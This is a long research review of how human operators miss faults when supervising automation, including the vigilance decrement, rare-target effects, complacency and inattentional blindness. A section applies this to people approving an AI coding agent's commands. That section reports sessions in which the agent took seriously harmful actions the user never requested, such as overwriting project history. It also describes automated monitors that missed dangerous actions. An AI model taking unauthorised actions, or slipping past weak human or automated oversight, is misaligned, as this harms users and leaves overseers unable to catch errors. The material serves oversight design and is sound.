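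In one experiment, 180 people acted as cybersecurity officers for 12 minutes. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four numbers and judged whether together they indicated malicious activity, as the numbers did on a fifth of trials. Between the first and last four minutes, the share of trials on which people lapsed and guessed rose from 5 to 7 percent, and the share of those guesses that were "yes" fell from 70 to 56 percent. The share of malicious cases they caught hardly changed, partly because they also became more accurate at judging the numbers.

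The same laboratory then tried to provoke a loss of sensitivity. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) showed 356 people 40 noisy displays a minute and asked them to report when two small marks were unusually far apart. Over time, participants adopted stricter criteria, lapsed more and guessed "yes" less often, but there was decisive statistical evidence against a loss of sensitivity. An earlier study of 99 people, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, had found evidence that criterion, sensitivity and lapses all changed. Some researchers still report large losses of sensitivity. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, d′ fell strongly over 18 minutes, though less when participants received regular feedback. That study calculated d′ from hit and false-alarm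 rates, so lapses could explain at least part of the fall.

The dispute matters for theory because the most popular explanation, resource depletion, holds that watching uses up a limited supply of mental capacity. As evidence for this theory, Wohleber et al. (2019) cite larger losses of sensitivity in harder tasks. McCarley (2025), in *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement*, calls the theory vague and at best qualitative. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, point to new studies in which performance declined less among people who were more motivated or interested, which is hard to explain if their capacity had run out.

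On balance, recent evidence favors stricter criteria and lapses as the usual causes of misses, though Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out lost sensitivity in every task. Operators late in a shift can probably still recognize a fault when they look at it, so the task for anyone running a supervisory post is to get them to look and to make reporting worth their while.

### Rare targets and the criterion

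The criterion may tighten during a watch because observers are learning how rare the targets are. Practice sessions often contain many more targets than the watch that follows. In the cybersecurity experiment, half of the practice cases were malicious. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supported the idea that observers report too many targets at first and gradually adjust to the true rate. The National Academies review adds that people who trained with frequent targets did better in later tests, whether targets were then common or rare. An operator who has just trained on a simulator with frequent failures may therefore perform better in the first week than a year later.

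In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The experiment varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2 to 36 percent across conditions. Hits and false alarms both rose with that share, as would happen if people lowered their criterion for reporting a larger disk when it was more common.

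The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe made the effect widely known with a task closer to airport screening. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner on images in which they had found nothing. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) reported that rarity made people less willing to say a target was present (a shift in criterion) but no worse at telling targets from other objects (sensitivity). Several attempts to correct the criterion failed, but short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked.

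Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained one than when 5 percent or fewer did. They received feedback only in the block with frequent threats, so feedback may explain part of the difference.

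It is tempting to see this as carelessness, but a perfectly rational observer would do the same. Such an observer reports a target when the evidence for it, relative to the evidence for a normal case, exceeds

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss],

where p is the share of cases that are targets. The best criterion is then c = ln β / d′, which gives a hit rate of Φ(d′/2 − c) and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−d′/2 − c). The table works this out for an observer with a d′ of 2.

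| Share of cases that are targets | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best criterion (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 1.1 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

The observer sees equally well in every row. In 10,000 cases of which 100 are targets, an observer who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad catches 10 targets, misses 90 and raises about 5 false alarms. That makes 95 errors, only 5 fewer than someone who never reported anything. Catching 84 of the targets would mean about 1,570 false alarms, and around 19 of every 20 reports would be wrong. This is worthwhile only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, that exactly offsets the 99 normal cases for every target, and the observer again catches 84 percent.

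Wolfe's observers missed far fewer than 90 percent of the rare tools, so the table does not reliably predict how often people will miss targets. Their task may have been easier, and people generally move their criterion less than the formula prescribes. The formula does explain the direction of the shift, and it suggests that larger rewards for finding targets could counter it. *Homo Economicus in Visual Search* (Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona, 2009) varied how often a target appeared and how much people gained or lost by finding or missing it. People detected a smaller share of targets when targets were rarer, but larger rewards restored detection.

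Operators decide whether to intervene based on the consequences they face themselves, which can be very different from the organization's. The owner of a customer database would accept thousands of needless interruptions to prevent one deletion. But an operator who stops the work needlessly hears about it the same day, and may never learn of a miss, so a low hit rate can be a rational response. An organization that wants more hits has to ensure that operators face little penalty for false alarms, and find a way to uncover misses.

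### Reduced checking of a reliable system

Operators supervising automation can leave the looking to the machine, unlike people in the experiments so far, who looked for targets themselves. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this with a simple flight simulation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Across two experiments, 40 people used the simulation in four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions, and they had to deal with any it missed.

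The system corrected either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block. For some participants the number stayed constant, and for others it alternated between the two. Participants with the constant system caught about 33 percent of its failures, while those with the alternating system caught 82 percent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. People in the first experiment seem to have shifted their attention away from the automation because they had other tasks to do.

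The second result should not reassure anyone whose operators have a single task, because the automation in these experiments failed at least twice every ten minutes, often enough to keep a person interested. When Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had participants watch for just one failure, participants were more likely to miss it late in a session than early. Gyles and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that the vigilance decrement also occurs in more realistic tasks.

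An operator can miss a failure without being complacent. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and Complacency* that a person watching several things must divide their attention, and will miss some failures even if they divide it as well as possible. Judging whether an operator was complacent requires comparing how often they checked with how often they should have.

The right amount of checking depends on the stakes. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each command carefully takes 15 seconds, a developer must read for more than four hours, on average, to find a dangerous one. That is worthwhile if the command would delete the only copy of a production database, but not if it would delete a scratch file. A developer who checks less by reading carefully only when a command touches live data is therefore not being complacent.

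The causes can operate together, but they leave different traces in an operator's records.

| Cause | What the records show | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on watch | Hits fall as the shift goes on | Hits recover after a break |
| Rare targets | Hits and false alarms are both low | Both rise when targets become more frequent |
| Reduced checking | The operator spends less time reading or opens fewer of the underlying files | Checking increases after the operator sees the system fail |

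These comparisons require a supervisory post to record the time of each decision, the false alarms and some measure of what the operator looked at, as well as whether the operator caught each fault.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest recent test of people supervising an AI agent. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it makes and sells Claude Code, a coding agent, and used the results to justify replacing approval prompts with a separate AI classifier that blocks proposed actions it classifies as dangerous.

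A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it would measure. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) blocked the command, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout the session.

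The fall from 17 to 5 percent may not be a vigilance decrement. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people, and testers who clicked through quickly may be overrepresented among those who had seen 50 prompts. Each prompt also stayed on screen until the tester answered it, and Broadbent found no decrement for signals of that kind.

Rarity alone does not convincingly explain the misses either. If the commands were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic describes, a tester who read them should have easily told them apart from harmless ones (a high d′). At a d′ of 4, a tester using the best criterion would still catch about 80 percent of dangerous commands if they made up 1 percent of cases and misses and false alarms were equally bad. Most likely, many testers did not read the prompt, though some may have read it and failed to see the danger. Reading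 times and the number of harmless commands the testers refused would help to settle this, but Anthropic published neither.

The setting makes it hard to say how well developers protect their own systems. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. But the testers risked nothing, because the planted commands never ran and the code was not theirs. A developer with a live database has more reason to read the commands and knows better what the agent should leave alone.

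Anthropic's data suggest that many real users do not read closely either. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 percent and attributed it to "approval fatigue". A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are harmless. If 1 percent were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. It is more telling that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they want something else, but they must have read it to do so.

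Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. Whether this reduced checking is complacency depends on what the agent can damage.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded them and found that 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the sessions that used the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work may explain part of the gap. The tester study is better evidence for how people compare with the check because both judged the same commands.

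### What the person adds to an automated check

A common argument for keeping a person alongside an imperfect automated check is that each will catch what the other misses. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives the example of a researcher who spots 80 percent of laboratory hazards and an AI system that spots 70 percent. If their errors are unrelated, only 6 percent of hazards (0.2 × 0.3) escape both. Anthropic's counts can be used to test this argument on real decisions.

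| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

The check alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers caught 6 more, raising the total to 943, or 89.6 percent. If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6 percent) of the 116 commands it allowed. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to recognize too.

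The gain is so small mainly because the testers caught so little overall, and less because of the overlap. Even 16 extra catches would have raised detection only to 90.5 percent. A person who caught half of the commands the check let through would raise it to 94.5 percent.

An automated check can also make the reviewer's job harder by making dangerous commands rarer. If one command in 100 is dangerous and the check stops 89 percent of the dangerous ones, about one in 900 of the remaining commands is dangerous. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who makes as few errors as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, would catch about 10 percent of dangerous commands without the check, but less than 1 percent of those that get past it. A company that adds a check without changing the reviewer's task should expect the reviewer to catch a smaller share of the dangerous commands that remain.

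However, the tester study may understate what a developer could contribute. Anthropic's earlier post reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in real sessions at the company. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a user who asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Developers know what they meant by their requests, but the paid testers had no project of their own, so they lacked that knowledge.

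## Why people miss unexpected and inconspicuous events

An operator can stay alert for a whole shift, read every prompt and still miss a fault, even while looking straight at the evidence. Some faults are unexpected, because nobody told the operator to look for them. Missing these faults differs from the prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets that they are searching for. Other faults are inconspicuous, because the faulty output looks like correct work.

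### What draws a person's eyes

People usually have to look at an event before they can notice it. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues predict where people look with a model called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives it in a simple form:

P(look at an area) = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

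Salience is how strongly the area stands out from its background. Effort is the work of moving the eyes there, which grows with distance. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to change there. Value is the importance of the task the area serves, multiplied by the area's relevance to that task. The sum is best read as a score for comparing areas, and modelers can weight the four terms differently. People seldom look at a display that rarely changes and sits off to one side, even if its information is important.

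*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) used an extended version of a visual attention model to predict whether pilots would notice a surprising event. The model simulates an eye that looks at two places in the cockpit each second. It counts an event as missed if the eye does not land on it within 7.5 seconds, or about 15 looks. If each look had an independent 5 percent chance of landing on the event, which is a simplification, all 15 looks would miss it 46 percent of the time. With a 10 percent chance per look, they would all miss it 21 percent of the time.

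They applied the model to a cockpit with and without a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a path through the air. Pilots following the path look down at the instrument panel, but the surprising event appears outside the window. The table gives the model's settings, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the miss rates from simulator studies with real pilots.

| | With the highway display | Without it |
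|---|---|---|
| Expectancy of change on the main flight display | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Value of the main flight display | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Value of the view outside | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Expectancy of the surprising event | 0 | 0 |
| Share of surprising outside events that pilots missed | 55% | 33% |

The model's predictions for six conditions, including these two, were all within 14 percentage points of the observed miss rates, and four were within 7. The test was not fully independent, because the researchers chose the 7.5-second limit partly for its fit to the same data.

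The four terms also apply to a coding agent's window. A label showing which database the agent is using might be small and gray, sit in a far corner and show the same name for weeks. When it changes from "test" to "live", it becomes the most valuable information on the screen, but the developer has little reason to look at it. Making the label red whenever the database is live and placing it beside the approval button would raise its salience and reduce the effort of checking it, without requiring the developer to be more vigilant.

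### How often pilots miss surprising events

Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, pooled 26 studies, mostly in simulators, in which pilots encountered rare problems they had not been warned about. These included an aircraft on the runway, a warning light and a mistaken instruction from air traffic control. All were clearly visible or otherwise detectable, yet pilots missed 32 percent of them.

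Pilots missed 48 percent of the first surprising events they met and 29 percent of later ones. The improvement came from events outside the window, where the miss rate fell from 50 to 23 percent. Inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41 percent of both first and later events, possibly because they already expect instrument faults from real flying. Some of the drop for outside events may be due to the highway display, since more of the studies of first events used it. It still seems worth telling operators which failures have happened before, because that takes little effort and may make the next one less surprising.

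The results for mistaken instructions are the most relevant to people who supervise AI agents through text. Some instructions were impossible, such as an order to climb to an altitude below the aircraft's current one. Others were possible but inappropriate, such as an order to turn onto a taxiway where another aircraft was coming the other way. Pilots missed 85 percent of the inappropriate instructions when they received them only as text, and 50 percent when they also heard them by voice. For impossible instructions, the difference was smaller (54 and 44 percent) and could have been due to chance. An inappropriate instruction looks normal, so a pilot can recognize the error only by checking the instruction against the actual situation. A developer faces the same problem with a well-formed command that points at the wrong database.

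These rates do not apply directly to other jobs, or even to airliners. Many of the studies tested pilots working alone, and a second pilot might have caught some of the events. Hooey and colleagues also caution that people may behave differently in a simulator than in the air.

### Looking without noticing

An operator can look at the right place and still not notice what is there. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people counted basketball passes in a video, and about half missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

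*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it.

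Missing a gorilla on a scan may be harmless because radiologists never need to find one, so Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) tested a medically important abnormality in *The invisible breast cancer*. They asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules, and the final scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimeters across. When asked whether that scan showed signs of breast cancer, 33 of the 50 (66 percent) answered "no". A second group of 30 radiologists saw the same scan with a list of possible abnormalities that included a breast mass, and only one of them missed it. The mass was therefore easy to see for someone who was considering it, but naming it probably made the second task unusually easy, so other checklists may not work as well.

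Radiologists' years of experience and the number of chest scans they read each week did not predict who missed the mass. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were even more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They interpret this as a sign of skill, because experts filter out what is irrelevant to the comparison. But in a simulated traffic stop cited by Hults and colleagues, experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard less often than trainees did (33 versus 58 percent). The results probably differ because officers learn to check for weapons, whereas fingerprint analysts have no reason to check for animals.

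A meta-analysis covering 74 samples found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects, so hiring sharper people probably won't solve the problem. Two reviewers with the same instructions may well overlook the same things. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a reviewer who has a different goal or different expectations. For an AI agent, one person could check whether the work meets the request while another looks only at what else the agent changed.

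People who deny noticing something may still have taken in part of it. In the first experiment of *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people compared the arms of a cross while an unexpected red line flashed to one side. About 29 percent said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked which side the line had been on, 64 percent of this group answered correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. This would happen if about a quarter of them knew the answer and the rest guessed. Later experiments included trials with no extra object, which let the researchers measure how much evidence people required before saying "yes", and they required a lot. Some apparent blindness is therefore reluctance to report. A specific question may bring out information that "Did you notice anything unusual?" does not, though noticing a brief flash in a laboratory is very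 different from noticing a tumor on a scan.

Change blindness is a related failure. *The hazards of perception* explains that people have trouble noticing a change that occurs while their view is interrupted, even by a blink or an eye movement. In one experiment, workmen carried a door between a pedestrian and a stranger who were talking, and another person took the stranger's place. Only half of the pedestrians noticed. An operator who turns to a second screen and back can miss a changed value in the same way. *Supporting dynamic change detection* adds that busy, changing displays can overload operators and make them miss critical events. A list of recent changes can help, because operators then do not have to compare the screen with their memory of it.

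Recording where operators look therefore does not establish what they noticed. Pilots can look at an instrument without becoming aware of what it shows, as Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*. Wickens found something similar with a simulated robotic arm. Participants practiced for several hours with automation that worked perfectly, then had a trial in which its guidance was wrong and led the arm into a table. They hit or nearly hit hazards more often than a model based on eye movements had predicted. Wickens concluded that they were looking without mentally attending to what they saw.

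### Errors that look like correct work

Anyone who thought to look for the gorilla or the breast mass could see it, but an error in an AI agent's work may not be visible until the operator does something to reveal it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied each step of this process in 36 people who supervised a coding agent.

Each participant used the agent to write six short Python functions and had to run automatic checks before handing over the code. Two functions were correct. Two contained a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The other two contained a visible failure, which the checks caught and a comment pointed out. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

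The researchers obtained usable results for 71 silent-defect tasks. From the messages, test runs and edits, they worked out how far each participant got.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that went no further on this path |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the required checks alone |
| Did some extra checking | 65 | 23 did only general checks; 2 fixed the defect another way |
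| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 5 looked into a different risk |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
| Recognized the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | |

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 defects, or 39 percent, including two that they fixed another way. A manager who only asked whether people had done extra checking would have recorded 92 percent. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants had not produced evidence that revealed the defect, so they had nothing to notice. When they did have such evidence, they fixed the defect in 26 of 35 cases.

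The boundaries between stages are approximate because they depend partly on how the researchers classified what participants wrote, and two researchers agreed on 75 percent of a sample. But a few disputed cases can't explain the drop from 65 tasks with extra checking to 35 with revealing evidence.

### The billing task

One of the six functions had to add up what each member owed. An approved charge increases the total, a refund reduces it, and a cancelled charge has no effect. The silent defect made the function ignore refunds as if they were cancelled charges. The table uses invented amounts to show what different tests would reveal.

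| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code | Exposes the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 | No |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 | No |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 | Yes |

A test can expose an error only if correct and faulty code give different results. If both give the same total for the supplied example, rerunning that example cannot expose the error. The test with a cancelled charge shows more thought and checks a real requirement, but it covers a part of the function that works.

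Any refund would change the total, but a refund equal to the charges makes the mistake easier to recognize because the tester knows before running the code that the member should owe nothing. With a long list of charges and a small refund, a tester might accept a wrong total because it looks plausible. A careful reader could also find the defect in the code without running a test.

Asking the agent to "check the code" is also a weak test, because an agent that has misunderstood how refunds work may check the code against the same misunderstanding. It can still help with testing if the person supplies the case, for example by asking it to run a charge and an equal refund and show the result.

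Participants caught the billing defect in 9 of 12 tasks, more often than any other. They did worst on a function that merged overlapping class times, catching its defect in 1 of 12. The defect was that it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 in the same room. To expose this, a tester had to think of testing one class that started exactly when another ended. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on this task and 6.1 on billing, so time alone did not lead them to the right test.

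### Confidence and expertise

Participants who missed a defect were usually confident that the solution met all the requirements, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent). Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for resolved ones, and it barely changed after participants saw their results for the first three tasks. An operator's confidence is therefore a poor indicator of whether the work is correct.

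People do not always misjudge themselves this badly. McAnally, Morris and Best (2017), in *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, asked novices to spot changes on military-style displays and found that their confidence after each answer matched their performance reasonably well, possibly because they knew the task was to find a change. In the coding study, passing checks gave participants a reason to think there was nothing to find. As one explained, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

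Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful. People tended to rate themselves as more thorough than usual on tasks where they caught the defect, but one person's rating could not be compared with another's. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into fixing it. They spent a larger share of those tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so measuring attention by keystrokes would make them look less attentive on the tasks where they succeeded. Eye movements, heart measurements and breathing measurements did not reliably separate successes from failures.

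Programming skill helped. Beginners resolved 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the radiology findings if expertise helps mainly when it includes knowing what could be wrong. A good programmer knows that boundaries and duplicates often cause trouble, but people may not learn this by delegating tasks to an agent, even after hundreds of them.

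### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people check an agent's work more closely after a visible failure but quickly stop once the agent succeeds again. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

This is weak evidence, because the 11 tasks came from just six people. The two groups also received different mixes of tasks, and some defects were much harder than others, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Participants resolved 39 percent of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the extra care had simply worn off, their success should have returned to about that level, or about four of the 11 tasks. They resolved only one, which suggests that chance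 or harder tasks account for part of the difference. It would be unwise to assume that an operator who has just seen a failure will stay careful for long, but the study can't show how long the effect lasts.

Learning about their own mistakes may have had a more lasting effect. Between the first and second rounds, participants saw how all their solutions had performed, including any defects they had missed. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 to 51 percent. Their rate of extra checking barely changed, from about 92 to 91 percent, but they recognized the defect far more often in the second round. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and some participants had begun to suspect a trap.

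### What evidence would expose the error?

The practical rule is to ask what evidence would expose an error and whether the operator obtained it, not just whether the operator looked. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test this rule as an intervention, but it addresses the stage where most of their participants failed.

The planner can start with the list of events from the time budget and, for each one, write down an observation that would differ if the error were present. If an agent might delete live customer records while clearing out test data, the developer needs to see which database the command will reach and how many records it will remove. If the test database has 200 records and the live one has 40,000, showing the count makes them hard to confuse. If the agent might keep sending emails after an order to stop, the planner can use the mail server's log as evidence, because the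 agent's own report could be wrong.

The rule also shows when an operator should decline to answer. A remote agent can say that a school bus has no active signals only if the image shows the lights and stop arms clearly enough to tell. Otherwise, the agent should answer "I can't tell", so the prompt should offer that option as well as "No".

To check an AI agent's work, the reviewer can find, for each requirement, the smallest case in which breaking it would change the result. They should write down the expected answer before running the test, so that a plausible output does not persuade them. A short record such as "charge and equal refund, expected 0, got 0" shows a manager what the reviewer tested, unlike a ticked "reviewed" box. This takes time, so it makes sense to require it only where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

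## Keeping the operator involved between events

An operator who knows what evidence would expose an error must still be following the work when the error occurs. If the system rarely fails, weeks can pass without anything requiring the operator to think. Whoever designs the operator's job can automate less, give the operator a share of the work, shorten monitoring periods, schedule practice, insert known errors or monitor the operator's attention. All of these measures take time, cost money or reduce goodwill, and only some are supported by experiments.

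### How much to automate

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, and studied what happened when it failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and how much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept while the program worked. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this out-of-the-loop problem was the change from actively working out decisions to passively reviewing them. For example, a developer who writes a database command has to decide which records it will affect, but one who reviews an agent's command can approve it because it looks reasonable.

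If passivity is the problem, a designer can stop short of full automation. Kaber and Endsley compared ten levels of automation in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997). They divided control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and gave each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty students played a simulation in which they earned points by eliminating boxes in time as the boxes moved toward the center of a screen. There were always too many to eliminate them all. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times and left the student to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about the situation.

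| Measure | Where students did well | Where they did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with | The person planned and chose, and the computer helped carry out the choice | Manual control, and levels where the computer also helped to plan |
| Boxes that reached the center | The computer generated the options, alone or with the person | Manual control |
| Recovery after a failure | The person took part in carrying out each action | The person or computer queued actions in advance |
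| Understanding of priorities and progress | The computer selected the option, alone or with the person | The person selected the option |

No level of automation did best on every measure. "Batch processing", in which students lined up boxes for the computer to eliminate, was among the best levels for output and the worst for recovery. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students who queued actions were thinking about future boxes and ignoring the current state of the system. Similarly, a developer who gives an agent ten tasks in a row may be planning the eleventh when the third goes wrong. However, the students had six failures in 20 minutes, so the experiment tests recovery from frequent failures and not whether people notice a rare one.

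A designer can also automate most of a task but leave the final decision to the person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested this with a simulated weapon system. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and their tracking errors were lower under both than under manual control.

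### Whether more automation makes failures worse

More automation is expected to improve performance while it works but leave people performing worse when it fails. Wickens called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested it in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or took on a later stage. The stages were gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

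For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which, if there are no ties, is

τ = (pairs in which the measure rose − pairs in which it fell) / all pairs,

where each pair compares a less automated condition with a more automated one. It runs from −1 to +1. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after people had to take over, and −0.29 for situation awareness. These values support the lumberjack effect but give only its direction. A planner cannot use them to estimate how many more failures an operator will miss.

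The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments where the automation moved from analyzing information to choosing an action, with a tau of −0.90 for performance after a failure. This evidence is limited, because the figure appears to come from only two experiments, whose values of −0.82 and −1.00 average to about −0.90. Leaving the choice of action to the operator is still sensible advice, since the weapon-release experiment also supports it.

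The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale simulator, where they worked through realistic procedures with a computerized aid that did varying amounts of the work. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how the crews handled failures. They advised practitioners to be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

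Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who conducted the meta-analysis, disputed this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected that a plant valve had failed, while the automated aid kept working. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked crews which plant values were important, but a person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, and the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. The experiment also included only eight crews. With that many, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' difference scores.

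Endsley agreed with most of this in a 2024 reply, but accepted the valve fault as a realistic failure. She added that every crew met four similar valve faults, so the later ones can hardly have surprised them, and that the crews had no competing task to distract them. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that no measure of situation awareness is validated well enough for process control, which would also apply to the measures their critics prefer.

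In the plant study, experienced crews used a more automated aid without an obvious loss of awareness, but they had no other tasks, and the study was too small to rule out a harmful effect. Endsley also cited 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, of which 58 percent involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. Professionals can therefore lose awareness too, but a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which automation prevented one, so it cannot show whether more automation makes accidents more frequent. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider the question open for complex work. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex plants are too unpredictable to deduce performance from a scale of automation levels, and that researchers should build design principles from observation.

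A simulated air traffic control experiment with 192 participants suggests that the design of the aid can matter as much as the amount of automation. The automation failed only once, which makes the experiment closer to real supervision. When the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself, adding a display that highlighted the conflicts helped participants notice a failure to resolve one 23.6 seconds sooner and lowered the share who missed it by 8 percentage points. But if the highlighting failed as well, the share who missed the failure was 15 points higher than with no highlighting. A label that marks dangerous commands could have the same drawback for a developer if it depends on the same mistaken information as the agent.

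In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak (2026) considers it an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds for generative AI, because researchers established it with trained people in narrow domains. Until someone tests this, it seems prudent to expect operators to recover less well when an AI system chooses the actions and they have other work to do.

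### Who does what, and when

Adaptive automation changes the division of work between the operator and the automation during the day, according to the situation, the operator's condition or the operator's performance. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested whether a short period of manual work would improve later monitoring. They used much the same flight simulation as in the 1993 complacency experiments, with automation watching the engine gauges. People detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then had to watch the gauges without automation for ten minutes, and afterward they detected significantly more failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated. The experiment lasted 90 minutes, so it did not test whether the benefit would last until the next day.

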